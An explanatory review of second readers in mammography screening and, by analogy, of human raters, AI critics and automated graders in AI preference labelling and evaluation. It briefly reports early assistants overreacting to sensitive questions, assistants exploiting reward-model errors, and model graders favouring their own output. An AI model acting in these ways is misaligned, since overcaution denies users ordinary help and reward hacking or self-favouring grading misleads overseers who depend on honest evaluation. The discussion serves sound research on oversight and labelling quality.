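Double reading requires two specialists to read each woman's mammograms, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Researchers have therefore tested whether software could do some of the second reader's work. The software may mark suspicious spots for a single reader, select which women's mammograms get two readers, or produce a separate assessment that the readers don't see.

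### Software that marks suspicious spots

The older kind of software, called computer-aided detection, marks areas of a mammogram that look abnormal, and the reader decides whether to act on each mark. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) report in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* that the software makes about two false marks per woman and 400 false marks for every true one. The reader therefore has to dismiss nearly all the marks while staying alert to the few that are true.

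*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the main British test, a trial called CADET II with 31,057 women at three English centres. For 28,204 of them, the centres had the same mammograms read both by two readers without detection software and by one reader with it. The two readers found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women, and the single reader with software found 7.02. But the single reader recalled 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for double reading.

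Both methods found the same 170 cancers. Double reading found another 29, and the single reader with the software found a different 28. The researchers used the total of 227 to calculate sensitivities of 87.7% for double reading and 87.2% for the single reader with the software. That total leaves out any cancer that both methods missed, so the true sensitivities were probably lower.

The extra recalls also used up much of the saving. In *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) estimated that dropping the second reader would save £1,176 per 1,000 women, but that the extra follow-up tests would cost £764. After equipment and training costs, a large screening unit would spend £227 more than before.

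American researchers compared how well radiologists read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection software. Contemporary OB/GYN summarizes a study of 43 facilities in which specificity was 90.2% without the software and 87.2% with it, biopsies rose by about a fifth, and cancer detection did not change. American centres still went on to use the software for almost three quarters of screening mammograms, according to NEJM Clinician. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) describes a later study of more than 625,000 digital mammograms, which found no improvement in any measure of accuracy.

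### The Swedish trial

Newer AI systems also estimate how likely the whole mammogram is to show cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used these estimates to decide how many people should read each case. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used AI to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of women would get each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists switched the marks on only after reading the mammogram without them.

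The AI labelled about the riskiest 1% as "extra high risk", and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Radiologists could send difficult cases in either group to a meeting of two colleagues. When two people read a case, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, as was normal in that region.

The table shows how the AI sorted the women in its group at the interim analysis, after 80,000 women had joined the trial. It leaves out 306 women whose mammograms the AI could not score.

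| AI score | Women | Radiologists per case | AI marks | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 |

By then, AI support had reduced the number of readings, including those at the meetings, by 44.3%. The reduction over the whole trial was almost the same. Lång and colleagues did not measure reading time, which could have fallen by less than the number of readings if the AI's marks slow readers down.

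*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and recall for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
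| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in return for the reduced workload. The trial therefore met its main goal, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

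The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 from appearing later. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer.

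Chance could explain part of this gap of 65 cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared in the next screening round, in which case the 73.8% sensitivity reported for standard reading is too high. Others may have been overdiagnosed. If all 65 were, excluding them would reduce the AI group's sensitivity to about 77%. The types of cancer give some evidence of both earlier detection and overdiagnosis. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were of the lowest grade, but AI-supported reading also found 16 of an aggressive type called triple-negative, compared with 6 for standard reading. It found no more low-grade DCIS than standard reading did.

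### Better allocation or better reading

In the trial, the AI determined how many radiologists read each case, gave them a risk rating and marked suspicious spots. No group of women received only one of these changes, so the trial can't show whether the gain came from allocating readers better or from radiologists reading better with the AI's marks.

The radiologists' workload fell because some exams were allocated to one reader instead of two. That allocation cannot by itself explain the extra cancers found, because no woman had more than the two readers she would have had without AI. Unless the extra cancers were due to chance, they must have come from something that changed how the radiologists read.

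In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers examined 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. On average, they were better at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without when they had AI support.

Knowing the risk score could also help radiologists. About one in 14 women with a score of 10 had a cancer found, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary Swedish screening. If radiologists miss fewer cancers when they expect to see more of them, as in Evans and colleagues' experiment, sorting the cases by risk could improve reading even without marks. Lång and colleagues intended this, expecting radiologists to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among women with high ones.

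Lång and colleagues took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the AI had not misled the radiologists. The radiologists did not always follow its advice. In the whole trial, they recalled only 38.9% of the women labelled extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall most of them. But a stable false alarm rate doesn't rule out that radiologists wrongly cleared women because the AI had given them a low score. To check, the researchers would need to compare interval cancers among women with low scores with those among similar women whose radiologists saw no score.

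An AI can also act as a separate reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and those above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a service that kept both human readers and added an AI as a third. With the AI, the service found 24 more cancers and recalled 70 more women.

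These gains are smaller than the 29% rise in detection in MASAI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that letting radiologists see the AI's output may partly explain the difference, but the studies also used different AI systems. MASAI used one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single reading centre, so other services may get different results.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

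| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The differences between results with good and bad advice are large, but neither is compared with results without advice. Part of each difference may come from the correct suggestions helping readers, or from the 12 mammograms being harder.

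In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten English screening readers judge 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

The same readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the mammograms of 14 healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, so they were not simply doing what the AI suggested. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example that may explain this. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wanted to recall the woman when reading alone, but only two did when they saw the marks. A low score may reassure readers as an unmarked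 image does.

Every reader worked alone first, so the readers may also have become stricter by the second round for some other reason. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set because the researchers chose the cases to include many errors. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the AI misses a cancer, but not how often that happens in screening.

Deciding before they saw the AI's advice gave radiologists little protection from its errors in a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one grade. The radiologists followed the wrong suggestion in 36% of cases when they saw it first, and moved towards it in 34% when they saw it only after their own reading. The least experienced were swayed most often (42% when they saw the advice first, against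 30% for the most experienced), though each experience group had only two people.

Both rates fell to about 17 or 18% when radiologists also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But they always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Recording a first opinion did not stop radiologists from changing their minds, but it does give the service an independent opinion to compare with the AI's.

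### Giving good advice too little weight

Readers can also underuse an AI that is better than they are. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition with or without the AI's estimate, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

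The AI matched the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average is flat because opposite effects cancel out. The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's estimate too little weight and mistakenly treating it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

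An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. The shadow raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. The AI flags the patient too, and its flags are also four times as common in people with the condition. If the AI relied on separate evidence, the odds would rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if its flag depends entirely on the same shadow, the probability stays at 31%.

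In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a reader whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still benefits from it, but less than they could. A reader who counts the same evidence twice can do worse than they would without the AI. The researchers calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it would be best to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate.

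These results seem to conflict with the evidence of automation bias because the experiments measured different things. Even a reader who weighs an AI's advice perfectly will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, so to show that readers trust an AI too much, researchers must also count how often readers reject correct advice. Agarwal and colleagues' method takes both into account. But their AI was a 2019 model, and they judged accuracy against the opinions of other radiologists, so the result may not hold for newer systems or for diseases that a biopsy can confirm.

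### Critiques written by a model

A model that lists the flaws in an AI answer for a human rater does much the same job as software that marks a mammogram, and there is direct evidence that such a model helps. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. Reviewers who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

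The mammography experiments suggest that the greater danger is what the critique leaves out. A rater who reads a list of three small flaws may search less carefully for a fourth, serious one. Average accuracy could hide this, since it may rise even while raters miss more of the flaws that the model misses.

A team could test for this by collecting answers with known flaws that the critique does not mention, then randomly deciding whether to show raters the critique. About 37 independent judgments per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Taib and colleagues' study (71% to 39%) at the 5% significance level. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 140 per condition.

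The rater's final verdict needs checking as well as the individual scores. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates. Even when the trainees graded the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. A rater could likewise correctly mark a statement as false on a rubric and still accept the model's overall verdict.

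### An automated grader as the second rater

A team can instead have a model grade the answer separately, hide its grade from the human rater, and send disagreements to a second person. This design resembles ScreenTrustCAD and keeps the model's mistakes from influencing the first person. It is attractive partly because automated graders can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another, as in HealthBench. But the value of a second opinion depends on whether the two raters make different mistakes.

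Suppose two raters each miss a share q of the flawed answers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

both miss = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two raters each miss 20% of flaws and their misses are unrelated, both miss 4%, so the second rater catches 16 of the 20 flaws per hundred that the first missed. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and the second rater catches only 8 of the 20. If the correlation is 1, the second rater catches none of the 20, and the raters' perfect agreement is no evidence that the answers are sound.

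An AI grader similar to the model that wrote the answer is likely to share more of its mistakes than a person would. Both may have learned from much of the same text and the same preference labels. The grader will accept a false fact that both learned, and reward a confident tone if both learned to favour it. A person has different experience and can use information that neither model has, as the radiologists did with clinical history.

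Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). A model that grades its own answers may therefore accept the mistakes it made in writing them.

Using a model from another company should help if it learned from different material, but its errors may still not be independent. Different models can err in the same direction, as the four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* did by being too lenient. Models can also learn human errors, as Epping and colleagues' image classifier did from its labellers. People share mistakes too, so a human second rater is not fully independent either.

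A team can measure how often the person and the grader miss the same flaws by using a set of answers whose flaws it already knows. If each misses 20 of 100 flaws and their misses are independent, they should share about four. Twelve shared misses would suggest that the two tend to miss the same flaws, so the second opinion adds less than it appears to. The team should choose the flaws without using the grader, because a set containing only flaws the grader can find would make the grader look better than it is.

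A team could use an automated grader more cautiously by following the Swedish design. One person would check every output, and the grader's scores would determine which outputs a second person also checks. If the team has too many outputs for that and lets the grader clear some alone, people should check a random sample of the cleared outputs without seeing the grader's scores. If they find no violations in a sample of 300, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared outputs contain violations these checkers would recognise.

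## Preference labelling at AI companies

A team that relies on an automated grader still needs people's labels to train or check it. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of how they collected preference labels, and the chip company NVIDIA published one in 2025. Like programmes for film readers, these companies used entry tests and gave some items to several people, but OpenAI at first collected only one label for most items.

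### From recruitment to a finished label

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes each step of a project in which raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts. Before writing instructions for a larger group of raters, the researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed their disagreements.

OpenAI recruited that group through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New raters did paid trial work on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

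In live work, raters first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might miss. They then used a nine-point scale to rate their confidence that one summary was better than the other.

About 10 to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters where they had differed from colleagues. The researchers also labelled some comparisons themselves, answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest raters.

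OpenAI usually had only one rater judge each comparison, because it preferred labelling more comparisons to getting several opinions on each. Two raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. When three raters judged the same comparison, their majority agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

That gain looks small partly because the researchers also made mistakes. If every comparison had a right answer and each person, researchers included, independently chose it 83% of the time, two people would agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). A majority of three would be right 92% of the time but would match a researcher only 78% of the time, close to what OpenAI observed. The real gain in accuracy was probably smaller than this rise from 83% to 92%, because people tend to err on the same hard comparisons and some comparisons have no right answer.

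The reward model became less accurate when the researchers left out labels that raters gave with low confidence. Leaving out the raters with poorer agreement did not improve its accuracy.

Other OpenAI projects used more second opinions. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work, and the first rater could respond. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that about 5% of tasks were each given to ten raters to check whether they agreed.

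### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote their own replies to sensitive requests, and stated which topics and cultural groups they could judge. OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement with its researchers on flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but did not apply these thresholds strictly.

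For each request, raters scored every answer from 1 to 7, noted problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers. Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs for training the reward model, and ranking nine produces 36.

OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from labels made under different priorities from those OpenAI used to judge the finished model.

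*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a looser approach at Anthropic. Raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn, relying mostly on their own judgement of what was helpful or harmful. Anthropic selected raters by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, rather than by how often they agreed with others. At one stage, about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, so a few people's habits could have strongly influenced the model.

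The table shows how often people agreed in these projects. The last column is kappa, assuming that chance agreement is 50%.

| Project | People compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Two raters | 72% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| InstructGPT | Two raters who labelled training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two raters from a separate group | 77.3% | 0.55 |
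| Anthropic's assistant | A rater and a researcher | About 63% | 0.26 |

Members of the separate InstructGPT group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other slightly more often than the labellers who had. Anthropic's lower figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, which its researchers suspected were harder than usual. The tasks also differed, so the table can't show which company had better raters.

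### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, each labelled by three to five people. Scale AI and the translation company Translated supplied more than 6,400 raters. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. All raters compared two answers on a six-option scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and wrote a short reason for their choice. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

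For each item, NVIDIA then kept the three labels that agreed most. It dropped the item if those three differed by more than two points and otherwise averaged them. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which they attribute to strict recruitment and quality control as well as this filtering.

Filtering alone can produce a high kappa. Suppose three people choose at random among the six options, numbered −3 to 3 without a zero, and the team drops every item on which their highest and lowest choices differ by more than two points. About 28% of items would remain, and their weighted kappa would be 0.83. NVIDIA's raters were surely not guessing, but a kappa calculated after filtering is weak evidence of how much they agreed before it.

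An earlier NVIDIA dataset, HelpSteer2, gives a better idea of raw agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the labels that NVIDIA had removed, increasing the dataset from about 10,000 comparisons to 12,000. Weighted kappa was 0.39 for the restored dataset and 0.27 for MultiPref, a separate dataset with four raters per comparison.

The supplier may also influence the labels. Scale AI's raters mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's more often called it only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained raters differently, but Translated's raters also had different and perhaps easier questions. Wang and colleagues say that both suppliers took steps to stop raters from using AI models, but this does not show how often raters used them anyway.

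OpenAI did more review for an evaluation than it had done for training data. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal document or designing a factory layout. The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants and required those it accepted to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average.

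Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. With nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, testing one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI also built an automated grader but did not consider it a full substitute for experts.

Neither project shows what share of the labels behind commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude now comes from automated graders. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) surveyed major papers on training from human feedback and found that developers often explain their labelling choices only partly or not at all.

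Some evidence suggests that a model can replace an individual crowd worker. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people rated 900 AI responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with their average score at an alpha of 0.58, while individual raters agreed with the average of the others at 0.32. But a model that matches the average will also match any bias most raters share.

### Items, raters and task format

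Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the raters or the task design. They took 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data and had 33 computer science students judge them in two formats at different times. Students scored each answer from 1 to 5 in one format, and in the other they chose the better answer and recorded how much better it was. The same two students judged a given pair in both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

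Agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But when the researchers converted each student's scores into preferences, these matched the student's direct choices only 60% of the time. The items that students strongly disagreed about in each format overlapped by only about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the choice of raters.

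The evidence on items is weaker than this suggests. The overlap was higher than the roughly 11 to 15% expected by chance, so some items did tend to cause disagreement in both formats. The study would also have missed many ambiguous items, because only two people judged each one and they could agree by luck.

No student judged the same items twice in the same format, so the 60% figure combines the effect of the format with occasion noise, the kind of inconsistency reader N showed with the chest films. The evidence on raters comes from comparing the students with small AI models, not from comparing different groups of people. The study shows that scores and comparisons aren't interchangeable, but not how much of the difference the format causes.

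### Disagreement for good reasons

Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement between raters isn't due to carelessness. If it were, the usual remedies of retraining raters and discarding labels, which *Users as Annotators* (2025) also describes, would make sense.

A comparison counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This applied to 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read a sample of the diverging comparisons and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per comparison.

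| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the answers, and their classifications agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). A rater who seemed to prefer a longer answer may instead have missed a mistake in it. Still, training seems unlikely to resolve disagreements between two people who want different amounts of detail.

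A majority vote removes this kind of disagreement from the reward model's training data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that 60% of people prefer should score 0.4 points higher than its rival, and one that 90% prefer should score 2.2 points higher. A majority vote records the same winner in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary reward models' scores for two answers was about as large when raters were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every rater's label. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer distinguished the two cases better.

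Whether a team should try to reduce disagreement also depends on what it wants from its raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the developer's own standards to more cases than the developer has time to judge, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or, as representatives of the public, have some authority of their own to decide how a model should behave.

Checking raters against researchers' labels suits the first role, which is the one OpenAI described for raters in the InstructGPT project. But if raters are meant to represent the public, dismissing those who disagree with the researchers excludes views they were hired to represent. Coyne suggests that raters often can't tell which role they have and that this may partly explain low agreement, but the paper does not test that idea.

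Clearer criteria seem to help when the aim is to apply a developer's standard. *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper on a dataset of questions and answers labelled for harm, reports that the original criteria were too simple. The research team and the raters disagreed over whether an incorrect answer was harmful and how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control. After the team revised the criteria and began discussing questions with the labelling company almost daily, agreement rose over two months from 60–70% to 88–92%.

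That is a large improvement, but the researchers also required 90% agreement before accepting a batch, which gave the company a strong reason to match their judgments.

### Close comparisons and clear ones

Agreement also rises when one answer is clearly better. In OpenAI's summarisation project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, but about 80% when they compared a model's summary with a person's. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time. In GDPval, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as a company's models improve, even if its raters are as careful as before.

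In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether developers should prefer comparisons with high agreement. Using OpenAI's summary data, they trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons, chosen for the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a range of agreement levels, or at random. The set with a range of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced by far the least accurate.

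Gooding and Mansoor think that easy comparisons teach only obvious differences, such as bad grammar, while harder ones teach subtler qualities. But they chose their test comparisons at random, so the test resembled the sets with mixed agreement more than the two extremes. This could explain part of the mixed sets' advantage. The experiment is better evidence against training only on disputed comparisons than against training mainly on clear ones.

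### Professional work outside medicine

Experienced raters still disagree. In GDPval, two experts from the same occupation agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one called a tie. The automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Two graders who chose at random and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time, so the automated grader's advantage over chance was about a quarter smaller than the experts'. It also did worse on outputs from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was an OpenAI model and favoured similar work.

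The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66% of the time about which quality level was better. They usually saw different versions of the answers, so this figure probably understates how often they would agree about identical ones. Rankings from pairwise comparisons correlated with the lawyers' rankings at 0.38 for GPT-5.4 and 0.61 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. With just three quality levels to rank on each task, a few reversals can change these correlations a lot, so they are weak evidence that the smaller model is the better judge.

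In some newer evaluations, a model labels first and people check the labels. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people with legal training wrote rubrics, and a model scored answers to questions that had no single verifiable solution. One person then checked each pair of answers, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the person and the model agreed. This filter removes many wrong labels, but it also removes cases where the model and a lawyer would disagree, so it will tend to inflate the scores of similar automated judges.

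*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, also took its labels from AI judges. Three people with PhDs ranked the reports independently, then discussed any differences until they agreed. This is a stronger check if they could not see the AI judges' choices.

Criteria for judging such reports may also need to be specific to the question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people were little better than chance at predicting which report raters preferred. Rubrics written by a model trained to produce a separate one for each question were right about 65% of the time.

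A test's answer key can also reward the wrong skill. Wang and colleagues criticise RewardBench, once a popular test of reward models, because the correct answers to its maths problems used a different format from the incorrect ones, so a reward model could pick the correct answer without checking the maths. For some other questions, GPT-4 had decided which answer was right, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

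### When training rewards raters' mistakes

Developers train AI models to produce answers that score well, so a mistake that raters wrongly approve of can become more common, whereas a kind of cancer does not become more common when radiologists often overlook it. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that this kind of training rewards a model for exploiting quirks in the labelling process.

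Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful, yet they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring fluent but wrong answers as a common error in preference data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

Such an error can spread quickly. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a convincing but broken link, and the reward model always scores these highest. If the system writes 16 answers to each question and shows only the highest-scoring one, 56% of the answers shown will contain a broken link (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Anthropic often selected from 16 answers in this way when collecting data. A real reward model would not favour broken links so consistently, so the increase would be smaller. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself instead of selecting among its answers,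 but it also tends to make such links more common.

Anthropic tested whether an assistant learns to exploit errors in its reward model. It split its preference labels in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained an assistant to score well with one reward model and checked the assistant's answers with the other. The two scores agreed closely at first, but later in training the second reward model gave lower scores than the first, so some of the assistant's apparent progress came from exploiting the first model's errors. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

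This test probably misses the errors that matter most here. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of raters, so if most raters liked broken links, both reward models would learn to reward them and their scores would not diverge.

The question raters are asked can also cause problems. To collect data on harm, Anthropic asked raters to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies. The labels therefore showed what to avoid, but not how to answer a difficult request well. Early versions of the assistant learned to overreact to sensitive questions, such as by recommending therapy whenever someone expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help.

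Anthropic updated its models about once a week for five weeks and had raters compare the new models' replies, so that the reward model could learn from the kinds of answers that now scored highest. The raters weren't expected to do much fact-checking, so the new labels could repeat the raters' earlier mistakes. A team could instead have experts check a sample of the newest model's highest-scoring answers, where mistakes that raters approve of are likely to be most common.

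## Physicians and psychiatrists grading chatbot answers

Expert review of a model's answers works best if the experts agree on what a good answer is. Two studies of chatbot health advice examined how often experts agree. One analysed physicians' judgments for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. In the other, three psychiatrists scored answers to people describing mental health problems. The physicians disagreed mostly about particular answers, while the psychiatrists also seem to have applied different standards.

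### How HealthBench turns judgments into scores

OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 after working with 262 physicians. Each item is a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and physicians wrote a list of criteria for judging the reply. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion has a point value, which is positive for something the reply should do and negative for an error or danger. The grader decides only whether the reply meets the criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula for one conversation:

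score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

A single judgment by the grader can change a score substantially. In an invented example, a user reports chest pain, and the criteria give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting that it is safe to wait. The reply recommends an ambulance, doesn't ask about other symptoms, and includes a vague phrase about resting. It scores 10/15, or 67%, if the grader decides that the phrase doesn't suggest waiting, and 2/15, or 13%, if the grader decides that it does.

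Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 apply to many. OpenAI had physicians grade replies against these 34 so that it could compare an automated grader with the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments in February 2026. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion, and 94% of the cases have judgments from exactly two physicians.

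The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They disagreed least often (19%) on criteria about expressing uncertainty and most often (30%) on criteria about asking the user for more information.

### Why removing strict physicians would barely help

Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in these judgments. If OpenAI could have given every physician the same average strictness, two physicians would still have disagreed about a case about 21% of the time, instead of 22%. This estimate counts "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, so the chance that two physicians disagree equals the average squared difference between their judgments. Each source of noise adds twice its variance to that chance. The variance due to strictness is 0.0043, so it adds 0.0086, or about 0.9 percentage points.

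Borgohain and Mariathas also tried discarding the judgments of seven outlying physicians. Disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

Physicians may still differ in how they interpret particular criteria. When the researchers added a term for these differences to their model, it accounted for half of the 15.8% of the variance they had attributed to differences between criteria. A physician can be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, which an overall pass rate would not reveal. This suggests a team would gain more by discussing individual criteria with its raters than by looking for raters who are harsh overall.

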